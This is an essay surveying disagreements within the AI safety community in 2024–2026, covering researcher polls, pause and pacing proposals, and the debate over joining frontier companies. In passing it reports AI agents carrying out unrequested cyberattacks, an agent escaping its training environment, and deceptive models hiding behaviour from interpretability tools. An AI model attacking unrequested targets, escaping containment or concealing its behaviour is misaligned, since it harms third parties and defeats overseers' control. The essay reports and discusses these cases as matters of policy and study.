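The groups are closest on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. They differ much more on whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI and whether AGI is near enough to worry about. An academic could therefore accept much of the safety researchers' theory and still find their alarm excessive.

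The safety group was tiny, probably only seven people, since all its averages are exact sevenths. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. A gap of 1.7 points on a five-point scale is probably not due to chance, but a group this small, with such similar training, can't show how much safety researchers agree with one another.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and worry could easily be the cause of the knowledge, since worried people read more about the risks. Field also had participants read a short passage, which for some was Stuart Russell's case for taking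 alignment seriously, but their opinions barely changed. Reading a few pages isn't the same as knowing the literature, but the result doesn't support the theory that sceptics just need to hear the arguments.

### Why the surveys seem to contradict each other

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) appears to have found something quite different from AI Impacts. It was published in March 2026 but analyses 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The paper presents the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

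The same person could fit both results, since someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction may be certain that AI will spread misinformation, and so name misinformation as the bigger worry. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk, though many safety researchers would group all three. Even then the total would be no more than about 8%. Most AI researchers are more worried about other things, but that doesn't mean they think extinction is impossible, or even especially unlikely.

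O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe. They think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain the researchers' views are.

The AI Impacts results give this objection some support. Respondents asked when machines could outdo humans at every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, in the combined forecast. Those asked when machines could do every occupation gave 2116, though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Even for the same milestone, people asked to name the year for a given probability put it 17 years away, while people asked to give the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The graduates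 gave much lower figures if they had first seen example odds of rare events.

Because rewording the question can change the answers so much, the averages are a poor guide to the actual risk. They are more useful for comparing groups that answered the same question, but the summit's guests and the AI Impacts respondents answered slightly different ones.

A study's topic can also raise the level of agreement it finds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers interviews with 25 people, mostly from universities and frontier companies, in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But the interviews were about automated AI research, and fewer people might have named it if asked for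 their single greatest worry.

### What the leaders want more of

The summit's organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The clearest result was for human takeovers aided by AI, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. Forty-three of the 59 guests wanted more work on this problem, and the average score was +0.78. Work on improving the long-term future, rather than just surviving, averaged +0.51.

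Takeover by a misaligned AI, the field's original concern, averaged −0.14. Guests who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The question was about where extra effort should go, so favouring less work doesn't mean the second group had stopped worrying about the problem. One guest explained that all these problems deserved more support, but that the answers reflected which were most neglected.

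Technical research may have ranked low for the same reason. The guests could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields as most in need of significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical safety research, which placed tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. More than half of the field's full-time staff already do technical work, so a person could think it essential and still want additional resources to go elsewhere.

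A critic also pointed out that some guests may have thought they were saying which areas should grow, in which case they could vote for all of them. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another. Two people with identical priorities could then give different answers about misaligned AI.

In their memos for the summit, most guests agreed that the field was shorter of talent than of money, and that the companies' voluntary safety commitments needed independent oversight. They disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought researchers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be deadly in a more capable system. They also disagreed about whether getting AI systems to do the alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope.

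Concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the summit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports which three of 24 risks most concerned each of 272 international experts for the years 2025 to 2030. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%). Only 4% named power concentration in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but people there gave a single worry in their own words, and a risk is more likely to be mentioned when people can pick three from a list. Even with three choices each, nowhere near a majority of the 272 experts chose the same risk.

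### Who was in the room

The summit survey's biggest weakness is who was invited. The critic who guessed that the guests' outlook accounts for about 30% of thinking in the field also complained that the organisers gave guests a reading list that included memos by prominent people arguing for more work on human takeovers, then polled them and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

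The critic's 30% is only a guess, but if it is right and the other 70% of the field would average zero on human takeovers, the average for the whole field would be 0.3 × 0.78, or about +0.23. That is still support, but much weaker. The field as a whole would want less work on the subject only if the other 70% averaged below about −0.33. That seems unlikely, since the people missing from the summit include some who study concentrated power professionally.

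An organiser replied that the selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but accepted that the reading had probably influenced some guests. But soon after the memos went up, the organisers began ranking them by guests' votes. Memos about the risks of AI that obeys its owners did very well, while some that the organisers had highlighted did worse. The organiser, who didn't have the full data, also thought many guests had answered the survey before doing the reading.

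This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the memos swayed the guests. It doesn't address concerns about the guest list, because the same guests voted on the memos. A commenter named five groups as missing, but one guest thought two or three of them were decently represented.

The two groups missing from the survey, MIRI staff and academic machine-learning researchers, would probably have pulled its risk estimates in opposite directions. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a separate poll of 44 people, MIRI staff gave much higher figures than other respondents. Academic machine-learning researchers would probably have given lower ones. Including both groups might have left the median near 25% but widened the spread further, so the survey may well understate how divided the field is.

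The figures people give can also depend on their audience. A commenter on the poll of 44 recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers, and had also noticed giving unusually low figures for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes people who chose to attend an event at Harvard and were apparently more pessimistic than AI researchers. Before the event, they answered a lightly adapted version of an AI Impacts question about extinction, and their mean was 50.5%, with a median in the 40-60% band. The AI researchers' mean on the original question was 16.2% and their median was 5%. The two surveys also differed in other ways, including a change to the wording and more than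 two years of AI progress between them.

The AI Impacts survey also has a selection problem, because only 15% of the people invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that the results may have been biased towards alarm. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, a finding that 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction would imply that about 18% of everyone invited held that view. Nobody knows whether the bias is that large. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for a survey of this size, which is true but doesn't show whether the people who didn't respond were less worried.

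A set of polls from 2026 shows how much a panel's membership can affect its results. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports the views of 14 invited researchers, along with 1,444 votes cast on 15 questions by readers, mostly of the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML, short for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. One statement in the polls was that extra work on preventing suffering on a vast scale mattered more than extra work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the readers −1.2. A critic pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animals or digital minds, a much larger share than in the field as a whole. CaML agreed that the panel was skewed.

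The readers and the panel also differed on whether deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools for inspecting a model's internals. About 84% of readers thought they would, while the panel was almost evenly split. Both groups had trouble with the wording of the polls. One person told CaML that his answers could go from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the terms were defined.

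### What members think the movement got wrong

Older studies asked more directly about strategy. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean conducted 17 interviews between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes the community had made. Five people thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although worries about safety had contributed to the creation of all three companies. One interviewee thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had drawn politicians' attention. Three people thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one favoured a pause.

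These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone. Still, the interviews show that experienced people blamed the movement for opposite things. They also disagreed about research. Six named mechanistic interpretability as one of the most promising directions, and two were against it. The most common complaint, from nine people, was that the field relied too much on abstract theory. Many of the interviewees criticised MIRI in particular, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer them.

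In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company which does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It found them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it probably missed academics who don't read either. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents gave their own views and then predicted the community's. They predicted fairly well which kinds of research their colleagues favoured, but misjudged their colleagues' views on some larger questions. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, yet they thought their colleagues did. Most also thought a person could advance AI's capabilities and work on alignment at the same time, but wrongly supposed the community saw the two as incompatible.

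If the sample is representative, alignment researchers think their community is more alarmed and more dogmatic than it is. They could easily have got that impression from the forums, where a few confident people write a lot.

The surveyed researchers generally agreed that the field wasn't on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. AE Studio, which specialises in neglected approaches, took this as a reason to fund them. More than 60% of the researchers also agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A clear majority therefore favoured caution, but the statement combines two policies. Researchers who wanted regulators to slow the companies down could agree with it, and so could those who wanted all frontier training to stop.

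## Do its members want AI development slowed or stopped?

Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey favoured caution. By late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted limits on the pace of progress, so wanting caution no longer separates the companies from their critics. They still disagree about whether development should stop, who could stop it, and what conditions would have to be met before it resumed.

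### From a worldwide halt to no slowdown

MIRI and PauseAI want an international halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for one in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, superhuman AI would kill everyone regardless of which country built it or how careful the builder was. A company that stopped alone would achieve little because its rivals would build it anyway, so governments would have to stop all of them together.

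In a joint 2023 post, Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe wrote that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that continuing meant more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. They believed that many people in the community privately agreed but thought a halt infeasible, and so argued in public for milder measures. One was the "responsible scaling policy", in which a company promises more safeguards as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe argued that a halt looks infeasible largely because the people who favour it won't say so publicly.

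Leahy and Gabe called this silence lying, and most of the replies were about that word. One commenter said that somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most staff at Open Philanthropy or the AI companies believed in a halt. That question is harder for Leahy and Gabe to answer, because staff who disagreed with a halt wouldn't campaign for one either.

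Some hidden supporters of a slowdown do exist inside AI companies. In a 2025 online discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed, and would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees would publicly call for a shutdown.

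A ban on superintelligence alone is less strict than a halt on all AI development, and ControlAI's campaign for binding law is closer to such a ban. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would let companies keep building powerful tools for science and medicine but forbid superintelligence until its makers could meet agreed safety standards. His model is drug regulation, which requires a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. He accepts that people disagree about whether a superintelligence could ever pass such a test.

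Agreed limits on the pace of progress come next, and they need a fuller explanation because the companies' proposals are new and technical.

Many other people work on safety without asking for a slowdown. They expect the race to continue whatever they say, so they try to make the resulting systems safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was close to this view in January 2026. Semafor reported that he argued democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His proposals included safety research, transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China.

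Some safety researchers oppose a pause. The Google DeepMind researcher thought a ban might be nice in theory but had no realistic chance of becoming policy, and that governments would probably implement it badly if it did. The researcher also doubted that alignment was so hard that nothing short of a ban could work. Amodei (2026), the most prominent opponent, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

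### What the companies mean by pacing

Frontier companies adopted "pacing" as their word for restraint in July 2026, when 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and stresses that the signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They wanted to have the option in case they needed it.

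Their personal comments went further, in different directions. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion and said that humanity had to coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Gao's comment was much stronger than the text he signed, which was mild enough for OpenAI to endorse.

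Two months later Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power.

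Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says explicitly that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside confirmation, rather than halting training. In November he proposed writing these ideas into law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

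*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), from OpenAI, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Companies could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do.

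Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

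Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate. Kaplan doubts that perplexity can support a limit by itself. Companies train a model in two main stages, first to predict text and then, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems, write code and behave well. Perplexity measures only the first stage, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

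Kaplan's first objection matters a great deal if people expect a cap to nearly stop progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity have become more capable about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a strict cap would stretch one year of progress to 1/0.52, or about 1.9 years, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov isn't sure that the result would transfer to those models. The real slowdown might well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage would put more money into the second.

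Even so, safety-minded outsiders welcomed the data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing it even though doing so put the company at a real disadvantage. He also quoted a METR employee who thought perplexity was a better guide than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

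### Three texts and their signatures

Before the companies talked about pacing, members of the community had to decide whether to sign three shorter public texts.

| Text | What it called for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 50,000 people within two months, including Tegmark and Elon Musk |
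| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority, with no particular policy | Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio and others, but no head of an American frontier company |

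The pause letter attracted the most attention, and many people assumed its signatories supported a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails, mostly to the earliest signatories, received replies from 37 people and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe that anybody who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

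These signatories signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Several hoped to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious, which is a sensible aim if each company is afraid to slow down before its rivals. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and many were more worried about misinformation, jobs or concentrated power.

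The sample is small and overrepresents people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so it can't establish what all 50,000 signatories thought. It is still enough to show that a signature on the letter was poor evidence of support for a pause. The same caution applies to every open letter since, including those with more prominent signatories.

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk avoided the question of whether to slow or stop AI development by proposing no policy, but the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Max Tegmark personally offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the American frontier AI companies, and none of them signed.

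People gave different reasons for not signing. Someone at one of the companies told Tegmark that they would have signed if not for the effect on their career. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues could sign without harm and that, as far as they knew, nobody there had suffered for supporting California's bill SB 1047. This employee declined because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on it as opposed to AI in general, and also feared that a ban would drive development into secrecy.

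Tegmark thinks experts can settle the wording once there is political will for a ban, and legislators often do work in this order. But for a company, the wording determines whether next year's model is legal. Critics of the statement could reasonably want a definition before agreeing to a ban, even if some of them would then have found another reason to refuse.

Still, people who share a worry about AI don't always support the same policy. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 statement on the danger and the 2025 call for a ban, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the first.

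### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark concluded more broadly from the signatures that the community has split into two camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay written in reply to him, quotes him as dividing it into Camp A, which would "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which says not to race. In his account, members of Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first. Members of Camp B think racing leads to loss of control, tyranny or extinction. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding safety standards.

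He said this because politicians often assume that a person is either for AI or against it, and may not realise that two people who both say they work on AI safety can want opposite things. One supporter argued that the vague common label had kept together people whose plans would have very different results, and that it was time to say so.

Several people objected that asking "which side are you in?" would help create the sides. They argued that people who have picked a side find it harder to change their minds, and that advocates of a halt, being a minority, might do better in a discussion than in a fight. One critic cited climate change, which became harder to discuss in the United States once it was tied to party identity. Another doubted the comparison, since many countries have acted on climate despite American polarisation.

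The division into two camps also doesn't fit everyone. One commenter wanted great efforts at global coordination, but also wanted investment in safety in case those efforts failed, and didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop by itself. These views are consistent, because what is best if all developers act together may not be best for one acting alone.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes two strategies. Plan 1 is to get international coordination to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can work on one and still want the other to succeed. The essay argues that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who have more faith in Plan 2 might do more good by supporting Plan 1.

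This works well for a funder or an independent researcher. It works less well for a frontier company because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, anyone who isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to go faster. Anthropic has to choose whether to train its next model, but its executives could still support a treaty that would bind them along with everyone else. Few people in their position do, and the essay suggests that some have talked themselves into racing for status. That may be true of some people, but it is hard to prove, and the essay says there is no clear line between them and sincere believers in Plan 2.

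Part of Tegmark's description is also out of date. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which would require frontier models to go through technical testing as aircraft do. This is close to Tegmark's comparison with medicines. Amodei, who heads a leading frontier company, now also wants a slower pace, but he still opposes a ban on going further. Support for binding rules therefore no longer distinguishes the two camps very well, though they still disagree about a ban.

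### Disputes about facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to predictions about what a halt would do. If everyone agreed on these, some members would change sides.

The most familiar dispute is over whether anyone could enforce a halt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026 that America can't pause because China won't. Advocates of a halt reply that they are asking for an agreement that includes China, whose leaders would also die if the pessimists are right. Bessent's argument is a good one against America stopping alone, but it doesn't show that China would refuse a joint agreement. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though that is far short of a treaty that lets each side inspect the other's data centres.

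Companies in the same country have a smaller version of this problem. Each fears that its rivals would use a slowdown to overtake it, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for wanting shared rules. Amodei's outside evaluators are meant to let a company see that its competitors are keeping their word. They would be less useful against a developer that keeps its work secret, and the OpenAI employee expected a ban to lead to secret development.

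A pause might also cause capabilities to jump more abruptly later than if training had never stopped. If training stopped for three years while chip factories kept running and researchers kept finding better methods, a company could use all the new chips and methods at once when the pause ended. An OpenAI employee gave this "compute overhang" as one reason to oppose a pause. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium also took the problem seriously, and became much more pessimistic about a version that didn't cover hardware and research into better algorithms. Covering them would reduce the overhang but make the policy far more intrusive and harder to enforce.

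Another question is whether researchers would use the time well. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment with them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models a "gold mine" for such research and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

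He is probably right that a month of study is more useful now than it was in 2023. But his argument gives no way to tell when to stop. Researchers will learn more from each year's models than from the last, up to the point where a model is too dangerous to study. People who wanted to stop in 2023 preferred to be several years early because they didn't trust anyone to recognise that point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave them some support in September, when he defended a departing colleague's warnings about the race. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

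A longer pause also has drawbacks that a short one doesn't. A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed several, including that the arrangement might become less stable the longer it lasted and might create a bureaucracy that stifled useful work. The commenter also listed a strategy in which a leading company first builds something alarming enough to convince world leaders, then uses its lead to slow down. This might be the only way to get a serious pause if politicians won't act on arguments, but it requires the company to win the race, stop in time, and persuade everybody else to stop.

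### Disputes about values

People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about a pause, because a pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, some people would die during a pause who might otherwise have lived.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so that delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). This rough calculation gives no weight to future generations, and anyone who does give them weight will accept a much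 smaller reduction.

A reduction of 0.75 points is small to someone who shares the summit guests' median risk estimate of 25%, provided that the delay helps, but no delay could achieve it if the total risk is only half a percent. Much of the apparent conflict between compassion for the sick and concern for humanity is therefore a disagreement about how large the risk is and whether a pause would reduce it.

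No amount of evidence would resolve some other differences. Bessent said that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. A person who thinks life under an authoritarian superpower would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept more risk to avoid it. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, which helps explain why his plan combines a slower pace with continued limits on chip exports. Someone who thinks Chinese and American superintelligence would be equally fatal has no reason to care which country is ahead.

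Members also disagree about who has the right to decide. The 2025 statement would keep its ban in place until superintelligence had strong public support. One person who had signed the 2023 statement liked the condition about scientific consensus but rejected the one about public support, arguing that the public has often opposed things that turned out well. The opposite view is that a few companies shouldn't gamble with everybody's lives, however good they think the odds are. In their proposal, Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how it would decide.

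### How far the leaders moved in autumn 2026

Company leaders have moved much closer to their critics' view of the problem. In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In November Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Leahy and Gabe complained in 2023 that hardly anyone at the companies would say such things, so on this point they have got much of what they asked for.

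The companies have also delayed some of their own work. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are tiny compared with the decades that some advocates of a moratorium have in mind. Anthropic's delays are also voluntary, and it can drop them, as it did in February with its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally.

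Outsiders have noticed the same weakness. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would suit the leader. Amodei would presumably reply that he wants legislation and outside evaluators, and his November essay asks for both. Altman and Musk responded favourably to his September proposal, which suggests that rivals don't see it only as a trick to keep them behind.

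OpenAI's proposal now has the same structure as the 2025 statement that its chief executive didn't sign. Both say that nobody should go beyond a certain point until certain conditions hold. The statement sets that point at superintelligence and requires scientific consensus and public support. OpenAI's proposal instead sets a series of capability limits, and the main condition for passing the first limit is that people can still monitor what the models do. Companies would continue development up to each limit and would expect to pass it.

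The effect therefore depends largely on where the first limit is set. A limit below the models that companies are already preparing to train would in effect be a pause, even if it were called something else, while one far above them would let companies go ahead with next year's plans unchanged.

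## Do its members think safety-minded people should build frontier AI?

Members of the AI safety community disagree about whether people who fear the technology should help build it. Agreeing on limits to AI's capabilities wouldn't settle this, because somebody would still build models up to each limit. Yudkowsky and Legg had taken opposite sides by 2008, and in 2026 the disagreement became a public quarrel over Anthropic.

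In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander compared the relationship between AI safety people and AI companies to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Readers kept asking him why safety people weren't more hostile to the companies, and he answered partly that safety people had started the best of them.

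Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Alexander guessed that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, under careful leadership, so that nobody would need to race. OpenAI's founders also talked about the dangers of AI, but they can't have been trying to avoid a race, since competing with DeepMind probably started one. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the safety community and, by Alexander's account, so did most of a $580 million investment in the company.

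The founders of each new company wanted it to be more trustworthy than the last, and this produced three competitors. Critics can fairly call this a failure of the original plan, though there would probably have been a race of some kind without these companies, because other large companies were also working on AI.

### The case for taking part

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". His idea is that if one company shows that careful development can make money, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. He says this works much better when the careful company is at the frontier, presumably because rivals feel little pressure to copy a company with weak models. The best example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic introduced in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year.

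A frontier company's safety staff can also study new models before outsiders can. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that these executives see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, since more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. But when a more powerful model goes wrong, it can do more damage.

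The third argument is that governments listen to people who build the technology. A company can tell them what it has seen in its own tests, as Anthropic did when trials suggested that its models could help someone make biological weapons. It can also support laws that a trade association would normally oppose. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing California's SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

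Alexander called the argument for breaking with the AI companies "pretty slim". He argued that a campaign to shame them would do most harm to the companies that could be shamed, allowing those that cared less to take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. Safety researchers would also lose well-paid teams with access to the latest models, and the AI researchers they hoped to recruit might come to see them as enemies.

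But he said that he had invented the dates, and he admitted that the answer might change if the delay were 30 years instead of four. He was also writing before ChatGPT, when the companies were much smaller and had less money to lose by being careful.

### The case against

A safety-minded company that wants to lead in AI has to do most of what its less cautious competitors do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic that the safety advocate Nathan Calvin drew up in October 2026. The list includes an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The harshest critics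 think that Anthropic's founders sped up AI so much, first by working on the GPT models at OpenAI and then by founding a strong competitor, that no later safety research could make up for it.

Taking part also makes the race look respectable. When people who say that AI could kill everyone go on building it, a politician may reasonably conclude that they don't mean it. A worried graduate can take a well-paid job making models more capable and think of it as safety work. The case for taking part also depends on the companies warning governments plainly, and they may not do so. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that executives "express fear privately" but choose their words for the press to sound sensible.

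The last objection is that a company in a race will bend its own rules. If a company exists because its rivals are worse, falling behind them always looks like a danger to the world, and that danger can excuse almost any compromise. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic could never risk slowing down while a rival was close behind. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the remark better.

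### A worked example

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about joining a frontier AI firm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 35% if a careless firm leads the field and 20% if a careful one does. If safety-minded people stay out, the careless firm is certain to lead, so the risk is 35%. If they join the careful firm, it has a 50% chance of leading, so the risk is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 20%, or 27.5%.

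Joining therefore reduces the risk by 7.5 percentage points if it doesn't speed up the race. A faster race leaves everyone less time for safety work. Someone who thinks this adds 3 points to the risk gets a total of 30.5% and should join, while someone who thinks it adds 12 gets 39.5% and should stay out. They agree on how dangerous each firm is and on the careful firm's chances of winning, and disagree only about how much its entry speeds up the race.

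Nobody knows that figure, because measuring it would require comparing our world with one in which Anthropic didn't exist. The other figures are also disputable, and two of the arguments above, if correct, would change them.

| Assumption | Risk if they join, before any effect on speed | Added risk from speed that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 27.5% | 7.5 points |
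| The careless firm copies some safeguards, so its risk falls to 31% | 25.5% | 9.5 points |
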